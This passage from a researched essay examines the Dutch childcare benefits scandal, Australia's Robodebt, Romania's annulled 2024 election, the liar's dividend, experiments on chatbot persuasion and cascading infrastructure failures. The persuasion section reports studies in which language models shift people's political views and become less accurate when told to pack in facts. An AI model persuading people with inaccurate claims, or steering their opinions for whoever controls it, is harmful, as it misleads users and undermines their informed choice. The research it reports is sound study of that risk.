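An official who found even a small problem could label the parent a fraudster. The tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid if the childcare contract was missing a signature, or if the parent paid their own share of the cost late or incompletely. For example, a low-income parent might have childcare costs of €15,000 a year, of which the state paid 96% and the parent owed €600. If the parent paid only €500 of that share, the tax authority could demand the whole €14,400 back. Poorer families owed more than richer ones for the same mistake because they had received more.

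To save time, the tax authority also automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" for anyone it had labelled a fraudster who either had to repay over €3,000 or had received over €10,000 in a year. Nobody checked whether this was true. Parents with this second label could not repay in instalments, so the mother in the example would have to find €14,400 at once. The tax authority also had to show that the money it recovered covered the cost of its fraud detection, and money from wrongful demands counted equally towards this.

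Complaints usually failed because parents did not know what they had to disprove. When they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, officials consistently refused to tell them. Going to court did not help much either, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach to repayment until October 2019.

Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The affair became widely known in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month. A year later, Mark Rutte returned as prime minister with the same four parties.

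The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each, the minimum the government had promised everyone it had wrongly accused. These payments totaled at least €570 million. In October 2021, the minister in charge warned that settling the remaining claims could take a very long time, and the government was still working through them in 2025.

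### How Robodebt created false debts

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a series of debt recovery programmes that ran in Australia from 2015 to 2019. They used simple automation, not machine learning, and their central calculation was basic division.

Under Australian law, the benefit a person can receive depends on what they actually earn each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services spread this income evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department would demand money back unless the person proved that they had not under-reported their income.

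In this example, which uses invented amounts and a simplified benefit rule, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, a total of A$26,000. Her contract then ends. From January to June she earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. The averaging works as it did under Robodebt.

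| January to June | Using her actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she is entitled to | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Debt with the 10% penalty | A$0 | A$6,435 |

If her neighbour earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year and hid his wages while claiming the same benefit from January to June, he really would owe A$5,850. Both of them earned A$26,000 over the year, so an official who sees only the annual figure may have reason to ask questions, but can't tell which of them broke the rules or prove that either owes a debt.

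Department staff had previously used the data in roughly this way, reviewing about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asking employers for details if necessary. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, according to the extracts from the Royal Commission's findings in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

The department already had evidence that the method was unreliable. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). Some of those people could still have owed money, but a different amount. Few people on benefits earn the same sum every fortnight. In an analysis described in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Professor Whiteford found that almost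 nobody with an income had completely stable earnings while Robodebt was running.

To clear themselves, people might need payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many former claimants had moved and never saw the letters. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have expected to raise many debts against people who had not replied. Others logged in and confirmed their correct annual income without any warning that the department would average it. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

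### Why Robodebt lasted four years

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

By the end of 2016, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with obviously wrong debts. The government insisted that nothing had changed and attacked the people complaining. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into the scheme. Officials first supplied only a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded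 that the scheme was operating lawfully.

Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous decisions against averaging at the tribunal's first level. But these decisions were not published, and the department kept averaging other people's income, so a successful appeal usually helped only the person who brought it.

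The scheme ended in 2019, after victims brought court cases and the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme in June 2020 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). He had approved the development of the original proposal when he was social services minister.

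More than 440,000 people received false or unlawful demands. According to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, the government cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts, an average of about A$4,000 each. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the official inquiry linked the scheme to at least three known suicides.

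The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) took place only because a new government set it up after winning the 2022 election. It found that the scheme was unlawful, that its results were often wrong, and that officials had misled cabinet ministers and the Ombudsman. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Victims used evidence from the inquiry to challenge the original class action settlement, which had included A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, or about A$1,080 per person if divided equally. The agreement brought total redress to about A$2.4 billion, mostly in cancelled and refunded debts, for a policy that ministers had expected to save A$1.7 billion.

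Few individuals faced serious consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials preparing the original proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred no one for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

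### Small harms to scattered people

A debt of A$4,000 can be a disaster for someone on benefits, but it is usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Victims had to combine their claims before the harm was large enough to attract a major legal case. The Dutch demands were often much larger, but each family could see only its own file and might reasonably think the mistake was its own. In both countries, people who could have helped one another had no easy way to find out that they had the same problem.

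Both agencies also reversed the burden of proof. They treated a discrepancy or a small omission as enough reason to demand money, and left the person to show that the demand was wrong. Officials could have caught many errors by looking at individual cases. But Dutch officials did not know why the model had selected a family, and Australian compliance staff had instructions to send callers back to the website.

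Automation was more central to Robodebt than to the Dutch scandal. The Dutch repayment rules would have ruined families however the tax authority had selected them, and Amnesty describes the risk model as a small but important part of the scandal. Australian officials had occasionally used income averaging before Robodebt, often when the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual income, but they could not have applied it to so many people if staff had still needed to check each file.

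### What if nobody had been able to stop them?

Neither affair was close to an existential catastrophe, and both ended. The Dutch government fell eight years after the tax authority introduced its model, and Robodebt lasted a little over four years. This supports the view that democracies repair such damage, though compensation can't undo the deaths or the years families spent in poverty.

The repairs depended on institutions that a government can weaken. A few Australian officials misled the Ombudsman, which removed one of the main obstacles to the scheme, and it ran for another two and a half years. Ministers could also have tried to make averaging lawful. The Royal Commission noted that this would have required a retrospective change to people's benefit entitlements, which parliament and the public would have opposed. A government that controlled parliament and the press could have passed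 such a law anyway. The courts would then have had to enforce the false debts, unless the constitution forbade the law.

When institutions weaken, unlawful schemes can last longer and accumulate, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose a government starts one such scheme every two years, and the courts, the press, parliament and an ombudsman each independently have a 20% chance of stopping any given scheme in a year. A scheme then lasts about 1.7 years on average, and there is usually about one running. If each institution's chance falls to 5%, schemes last more than five years on average and nearly three run at once. If only one institution remains, with the same 5% chance, schemes last an average of 20 years and about ten run at once.

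No scheme is permanent in any of these cases, but total damage grows because new schemes begin faster than old ones end. As in the earlier model of resilience, the result depends on the rate of repair. The calculation also underestimates the effect of partial damage to institutions, because they rely on one another. Journalists use an ombudsman's findings, for example, and courts need documents that officials may withhold. A country in democratic decline could therefore lose much of its ability to correct such schemes before it lost its elections.

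Australia has tried to strengthen its institutions since the scandal. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, publishing important tribunal decisions, and requiring officials to help the Ombudsman. According to Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The Dutch debate is less settled. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risked discrimination. Four years after the Dutch scandal, The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reported that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia were still using algorithms to detect benefit fraud, and that these appeared to single out certain groups disproportionately.

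Robodebt was also unusually easy to refute once people understood it, because a few payslips could show that the average was wrong. A Dutch parent could not challenge a high risk score this way, since even the official handling the case could not explain the score. An agency that replaced averaging with a more accurate but opaque model would probably make fewer false accusations, but the people it wrongly accused would find it harder to prove their innocence. Journalists or lawyers might also take longer to notice a pattern among fewer victims.

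## Synthetic media, AI persuasion and trust in elections

The Dutch and Australian schemes ended because journalists, judges and voters could eventually establish what had happened. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, forgeries and propaganda have largely destroyed that ability. Elections especially strain that ability, because the losing side has only days to accept a result it dislikes. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election between its two rounds, partly because one candidate had gained an unfair advantage from social media algorithms and, according to the court, from artificial intelligence.

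### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an independent far-right candidate, had averaged only 5% in the polls, according to OSW (2024), a research centre in Warsaw. On 24 November 2024 he came first with 22.94% of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a liberal mayor, qualified for the runoff against him by finishing 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) records that the authorities then quickly changed course. On 28 November the national defence council announced that one candidate, obviously Georgescu, had benefited from massive exposure and preferential treatment on TikTok. On 2 December, after a recount, the Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result. Two days later the outgoing president declassified intelligence notes about the campaign, and on 6 December the Constitutional Court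 unanimously annulled the whole election.

*Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's reasons. Georgescu's online promotion lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election advertising. He had declared no campaign spending, which the intelligence notes contradicted. The court also found that the campaign had misused platform algorithms and made "non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence".

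Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared his case inadmissible. The right to free elections in the European Convention covers the choice of a legislature, and the judges decided that Romania's president is not part of the legislature, so they did not examine the evidence against his campaign.

Romania reran the election in May 2025, after the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing. George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, won the first round, but the independent Nicușor Dan beat him in the runoff by 53.6% to 46.4%.

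### What is known about AI's part

There is good evidence of coordinated online activity. VSquare reports that in December 2024 TikTok removed a network of 27,217 accounts that supported Georgescu. Together they had only 70,800 followers, an average of fewer than three each, but they didn't need an audience of their own. According to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), the network worked through a seller of fake engagement and posted large numbers of comments promoting Georgescu and AUR.

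Observator News' *A reuşit "Regele TikTokului" din România să influenţeze alegerile prezidenţiale din 2024*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, says the authorities accuse a cryptocurrency trader of spending almost a million dollars on TikTok to support the campaign for Georgescu. The trader replies that he enjoyed giving money to influencers and happened to support Georgescu. The article also cites a French government report saying that a hashtag of Georgescu's name got 73.2 million views on TikTok in a week. Romania has about 9 million TikTok users, so this is roughly eight views each, though a view can last only a couple of seconds.

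Fake comments, paid influencers and unlabelled advertising all predate generative AI. Neither Dobrescu's summary of the ruling nor the Strasbourg decision mentions a particular deepfake, chatbot or AI-written message, so the idea that synthetic media won the first round for Georgescu is an assumption. TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which is itself a kind of AI, probably did help to spread the videos.

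Russia's part is also less clear than many accounts of the election suggest. In Fakti's *Romania’s presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence*, President Dan says that Russian interference exists but was not a legal ground for the annulment. Some people took this as a denial of any Russian role, and he clarified the same day that Russia had tried to manipulate the election, according to ADZ. Gândul's *Ce conține raportul despre anularea alegerilor prezentat de AUR* summarises AUR's report, which points out that the intelligence notes had likened one online campaign to a Russian operation. The news site Snoop later found that the National Liberals, a mainstream Romanian party, had paid for that campaign. AUR has an obvious interest in discrediting the annulment, but Snoop based its finding on checks by the tax authority.

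Even the number of fake accounts is in dispute. The US House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) uses TikTok's internal documents to challenge the official version of events. According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, TikTok told the Romanian authorities and the European Commission that it had found no evidence of an alleged network of 25,000 accounts. This appears to contradict TikTok's own report of 27,217 accounts, but the two statements may concern different accounts or different dates.

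It is even harder to say how many votes any of this produced. The presidential administration argues that the court did not need to measure the effect, because Georgescu had risen from 3% in the polls to 23% of the vote in two weeks (Mediafax's *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* gives its full reply). That jump shows the polls were wrong or opinion changed fast, but it does not explain why. Septimius Pârvu of the Romanian think tank Expert Forum believes many people were voting against the governing parties, although he doubts Georgescu's growth on TikTok was organic.

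The vote margins give some idea of how large an effect would have mattered. Georgescu finished 350,641 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. If the illegal campaign brought in more than about one in six of Georgescu's votes, and those people would otherwise have stayed at home, he would have missed the runoff without it. The gap between second and third place was much smaller, so a campaign that took a few thousand more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi would have changed Georgescu's opponent.

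### How the remedy can also lower trust

Romanians who believe the intelligence notes have reason to think that hidden money nearly decided the presidential election, and those who doubt the notes have reason to think that judges cancelled it to stop a candidate they opposed. Both groups can reasonably trust elections less. The annulment did more to create suspicion of the judges than any fake account could have.

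Georgescu's opponents were among the critics. Lasconi, who might have become president two days later, accused the court of "trampling on democracy". OSW called the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the decision extreme and stressed that the same court had refused to annul the first round only four days earlier. In Swissinfo's *What Romania’s election turmoil reveals about TikTok’s political influence*, Pârvu offers an expert judgement rather than a survey result: Romanians already had little trust in politicians and parties, and the annulment spread this distrust to the electoral process.

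Letting the vote stand would also have done harm, by showing candidates who obeyed the spending rules that breaking them works. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Romania's election crisis* argues that the government chose the least undemocratic of its limited options, but that Romanian institutions had underestimated the social discontent behind Georgescu's rise.

The presidential administration now concedes that the court ruled on incomplete evidence because there was no time to verify it thoroughly, but says later checks have confirmed the court's findings. However, almost two years after the vote, Dan had still not published the official report he promised on Russian interference and campaign finance. The European Commission was still investigating TikTok in early 2026. Courts will sometimes have to act before all the facts are known, but people who are asked to accept such a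 decision on trust need to see the evidence afterwards.

Romanians do not seem to have given up on voting. Turnout was 53.2% in the first round of the rerun, slightly higher than in the annulled first round, and 64.7% in the runoff. But some people may have voted because they were angry about the annulment, so turnout is at best a rough guide to trust.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also do damage by giving people an excuse to deny the truth. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2019 for what a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Such denials become more believable as people hear more about deepfakes.

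In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story false and either said that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

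When participants had read about the scandal, both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect by the usual conventions in psychology. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed the politician when the politician did not respond, compared with 32% to 34% after a false claim. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

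Video was much harder to deny. When Schiff and colleagues tested the two claims against it in two experiments, only one of the four comparisons showed a gain. They had also expected the lies to reduce trust in the media, but found no such effect.

The remaining experiment tested the claim that nobody can tell what is true against two alternatives, an apology and a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim worked better than the apology but was not clearly better than the plain denial. Much of the dividend may therefore be the ordinary benefit politicians get from denying things, which long predates AI.

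A later and much smaller experiment suggests that video may offer less protection than it seemed to. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, real footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants who then read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at 4.39 or 4.07 out of 7, depending on the politician. Those who read an apology gave ratings of about 3. The false claim also made people more likely to think the video had been manipulated.

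This experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology confirms the drunkenness, so some of the gap may exist because confessing hurt the politician. The belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the effect. As in the American experiments, the false claim did not directly affect trust in the media.

More fakes could weaken real evidence even for a viewer who reasons perfectly. Suppose 1,000 genuine videos of misconduct circulate alongside 10 fakes that nobody can tell apart from them, and every politician shown denies the video, real or fake. A viewer should still be 99% confident that any given video is real. With 1,000 fakes, that confidence should fall to 50%. A genuine recording then proves much less, even though nobody has believed a lie. To be as confident as before, viewers would need other evidence, such as a reliable record of who filmed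 the video and when.

### How persuasive AI is

The two largest research projects on AI persuasion found that chatbots can change people's minds. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The models moved their ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points for those who initially disagreed.

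Personalisation, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Presenting many facts worked much better. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told to be as persuasive as possible, but this instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

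Extra training also made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Safeguards at the big AI companies would therefore cover only part of the problem, and OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a risk under its main safety framework.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters included four world champions, and the best performers in most of the human groups could win up to £1,000. Participants chatted by text with a partner without being told whether it was a person or a machine. The table shows effects relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

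| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers by 7.

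Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

### From one conversation to an electorate

A 13-point shift on a scale of agreement does not mean that 13% of people would change their vote, because someone who moves from 20 to 33 still disagrees. But of those who had opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who had talked to a human persuader. The experiments were about policies, and the debaters had picked the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. Voters' preferences between well-known candidates may be harder to shift.

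The effect on a society also depends on how many people have such a conversation. If a party got 5% of voters to spend 15 minutes with its chatbot, and each moved by 12.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would shift by about 0.6 points. Ten months later, the shift would be about 0.1 points. In Romania, 5% of those who voted in the annulled first round is about 460,000 people, and few of them would have volunteered for a long political argument. If a rival party's chatbot reached just as many people, much of this small effect could cancel out.

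The researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, among other sceptics, think fears about AI and elections are exaggerated because people's demand for misinformation, their limited attention and the strength of existing media all restrict the influence of synthetic content. A million extra fake articles would compete for the same few hours of reading. Schiff and colleagues likewise cite evidence that fake news makes up only a small part of what people read and watch.

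The sceptics' case is strong for propaganda that has to find an audience, but weaker for chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already bring them questions every week, sometimes about politics. Most chatbots are not instructed to persuade anyone. But a company or government that controlled a popular one could decide which positions it argued for, and its opponents could not easily reply in the same conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) warn that this could shift power from the users of persuasive AI to its suppliers, even if everybody had equal access.

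The fact that the effect fades is also less reassuring for elections than for opinions in general. A campaign that wins over a few thousand people on the last weekend needs them to stay convinced only until they vote, but the winner then governs for years. Voters in most countries can remove the winner at the next election, unless the winner has used the time in office to make that election unfair.

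### What a lasting loss would look like

No clear decline in trust can yet be attributed to AI. In four of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, between 23% and 33% of the people who read about a scandal but saw no response to it said they trusted the media. The last of these experiments took place in November 2022, before most people had used generative AI. Long-running surveys, such as the OECD's on trust in government and the Reuters Institute's on trust in news, can show whether trust is falling but can't isolate AI as the cause, because the same period also included a pandemic, high inflation and several wars. Researchers would have a better chance of isolating AI's effect if they compared similar places with different exposure to synthetic media, or followed the same people as their exposure changed.

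Trust usually falls during a disputed election, so a low survey result just afterwards is weak evidence of a lasting loss. A survey just before the next election would show how much trust had recovered. If trust was lower before each successive election, and lower than in countries without such disputes, the losses would be accumulating.

But people can become better informed by losing trust, for example when they stop believing a dishonest newspaper. Researchers could measure people's judgment more directly by showing them a mixture of true and false reports every year and recording how well they tell them apart. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. This is worrying, but without comparable figures from earlier decades, nobody can say whether people used to be better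 at spotting inaccuracies.

Researchers could also track whether corrections keep working. In one of the American experiments, a fact-check could wipe out the liar's dividend. It would help to repeat that experiment every few years, along with the comparison between text and video. If fact-checks stopped helping and false claims started to work as well against video as against text, a politician caught on camera would have much less to fear.

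Even that would not have to be permanent. People have always been able to invent written quotations, and societies have coped by relying on witnesses, signatures and publishers with reputations to lose. If video became as easy to doubt as text, people could fall back on the same methods, but they would need some courts, newspapers or public bodies that most of them still believed. A dispute like Romania's, in which people argued about the court itself, may therefore do more lasting harm than a convincing fake.

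## Cyberattacks and infrastructure failures as triggers of collapse

In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, and the failure spreads from one weakened system to the others that depend on it. Physicists' models of this kind of spread lend some support to the idea that a slow loss of safety margins can end in a sudden breakdown. There is much less support for the idea that the breakdown would be permanent in utilities' records of how long real failures take to repair.

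### Why two networks can fail more abruptly than one

Power stations need communications for their control systems, and communications equipment needs electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) built a simple model of two networks that depend on each other in this way. The nodes within each network are linked at random. Each node is paired with one in the other network, and if either fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it is cut off from the main part of its own network.

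A failure can spread back and forth between power and communications networks that depend on each other. If some power stations fail, the communications nodes they supply lose electricity. Other nodes that were connected to the main communications network only through those nodes also stop working. The power stations that rely on them then shut down, which may isolate still more stations. This continues until no more nodes fail or none are left.

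Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node, and S the fraction of all nodes in the main connected part of a single, very large random network. A node belongs to that part if it survives and at least one of its links leads there, which gives

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))

In the coupled pair, a node needs a connection in both networks, so the bracket counts twice. If M is the fraction of nodes in each network that still work, and both networks have the same k, then

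M = p × (1 − e^(−kM))²

Solving these equations for an average of four links per node gives the following results.

| Nodes removed at random | Still connected in a single network | Still working in a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks steadily and disappears when 75% of its nodes are gone. The pair collapses when about 39% are gone, while almost a third of the nodes in each network are still working.

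Buldyrev and colleagues write that the failure of a very small fraction of nodes can fragment the whole system. With four links per node, however, such a small failure has this effect only when about 38% of nodes have already failed and it raises the total to 39%.

The pair can become much more fragile if it slowly loses links. The single network fails when the surviving fraction of its nodes drops to 1/k, where k is the average number of links per node, and the pair fails at 2.4554/k. If k falls from 4 to 2.5, the single network can still lose 60% of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing less than 2%. A country that removed spare connections to save money might notice no difference in an ordinary year, yet have almost no margin left.

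Backup equipment, by contrast, can make failure more gradual. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a version of the model in which some nodes can run without a partner, as a server with an emergency generator can. The pair of networks failed abruptly when 80% of the nodes depended on the other network, but gradually, much like a single network, when only 10% did. If generators are neglected, or staff forget how to run equipment by hand, a system that would have failed gradually could therefore fail all at once.

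Such a failure might also be hard to recognise while it is happening. In simulations close to the threshold, the main connected part stays almost the same size through many rounds of the cascade and then suddenly vanishes, so an operator watching midway through could reasonably think the worst was over.

### Why real grids behave differently

Real networks are not random, and their layout affects how they fail. Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011), in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?*, confirmed the abrupt collapse for random networks. But when they coupled lattices, in which each node links only to its neighbours, the failure was continuous. Power lines also mostly connect nearby places, although a real grid is much less regular than a lattice.

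The model also misrepresents how failures spread through a power grid. When a line fails, its current moves to other lines and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, included this in simulations of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. They found that the grid on its own was much more vulnerable than a simple contagion model would suggest.

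Korkali and colleagues then connected the grid to a communications network that could measure overloads and order quick cuts in supply or demand. In two of their three versions, more connections made the grid more robust, because the control centre could stop a cascade before it spread. Connections did harm only in the version where losing a communications node immediately shut down the power equipment at the same place. They call that version unrealistic, since engineers design grids to avoid it.

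The Polish figures also show how far the random model is from a real grid. They give about 2.4 links per node, just below the 2.4554 that a coupled random pair needs to function. Taken literally, the equation means that two networks as sparse as Poland's grid could not function together even before anything broke.

But Korkali and colleagues studied random failures, whereas an attacker can choose targets. In their model, the communications network can fail but never sends harmful instructions. The connections that let a control centre stop a cascade could also help an intruder start one. Their results are therefore more reassuring about storms and worn-out parts than about cyberattacks.

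### When repairs depend on other broken systems

Buldyrev and colleagues' model has no repair, so it cannot show whether a collapse would last. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2015) adds repair to the model. After each round of failures, crews have a given chance of fixing each broken pair of nodes that borders the working part of both networks. If that chance is above a critical value, the cascade stops and the whole system recovers; otherwise the whole system fails.

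This quantifies how much repair is needed, but crews have to work as fast as the failure spreads. A blackout can cross a country in seconds. Automatic controls can act that quickly, but crews usually arrive after the cascade has ended.

Danziger and Barabási (2022) argue in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks* that there is still no convincing evidence that cascades in the power grid cause cascades in other infrastructure, and that communications failures rarely cause power failures. The standard example is the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003, which Buldyrev and colleagues used to illustrate their model of cascading failures. According to Danziger and Barabási, overloaded transmission lines triggered that blackout, and the loss of communications mainly made it last longer.

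One study of such delays used data on over 5 million power outages in the United States in 2019. For most utilities, the number of repairs rose in proportion to the number of outages 95% of the time. Repairs fell behind after large shocks, such as Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded parts of Texas that September. Within ten hours, crews had fixed over 95% of outages more than 30 kilometres from the flooded roads, but only 60% of those within 5 kilometres. A general shortage of crews would have slowed repairs everywhere, so the flooded roads probably caused the delays.

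In their model, two networks can end up in a "catch 22" where neither can be repaired because each needs the other. They stay broken even though crews could easily have maintained them before they failed. This is more likely when both networks are damaged in the same places at the same time. It is the best explanation in this literature of how a collapse could become permanent, and it doesn't require failures to cascade between the networks.

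Permanence depends on one assumption, however. Danziger and Barabási write the repair rate as

normal rate × (1 − α × (1 − y))

where y is the working share of the other network nearby and α measures how much the crews depend on it. If α is 1 and nothing works, repairs stop completely. If α is 0.9, they continue at a tenth of the normal rate.

Suppose that crews normally repair a broken node 19 times as fast as a working one fails, so that about 5% of nodes are broken at any time. If crews could work at even a tenth of that rate without roads, phones or mains electricity, the broken share would settle at about 34%. In a random network with four links per node, the remaining 66% would be more than enough to reconnect the main part, so repairs would speed up again and the network would escape the trap.

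The outage data fit an α of 1 better than lower values, which is a reason for concern. But the data come from places where the damage was local and outside help could arrive once the floodwater had gone down.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, a routine update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed Windows computers around the world. The update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that a weakness in the company's checking software had let the faulty file through.

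Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The Independent reported that television stations went off the air, flights were disrupted and hospitals cancelled appointments. One mistake at one company could therefore disrupt several industries on the same morning, which supports Kasirzadeh's account of how a disruption might spread.

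Recovery was slow for such a simple fault. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to apply the recommended fix to each computer by hand unless their organisation could automate it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows sensors online was more than 97% of the earlier level after five days and about 99% after ten. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the ten-day figure was close to normal. The five-day figure overstates how many of the crashed computers had recovered, because it also counts computers that never crashed.

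CrowdStrike also changed its software. Its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes an added check to prevent the same error and reviews by two outside security companies. Patients who missed treatment may have suffered lasting harm, but the computers were intact and the services resumed.

The CrowdStrike outage was easier to recover from than an attack might be. CrowdStrike knew what it had sent out, wanted to help and could publish instructions at once. Technicians still had electricity, roads and telephones. An attacker might have hidden the cause, destroyed data and struck again during the repairs.

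### The Iberian blackout

Nine months later, on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Shortly after 12:30 p.m. Spanish time, the grid voltage rose too high, and power stations disconnected automatically to prevent damage. Each disconnection helped push the voltage higher, which made more stations disconnect. Investigators from Europe's grid operators described it as a cascade of excessive voltage, and the Spanish government's inquiry found no evidence of a cyberattack.

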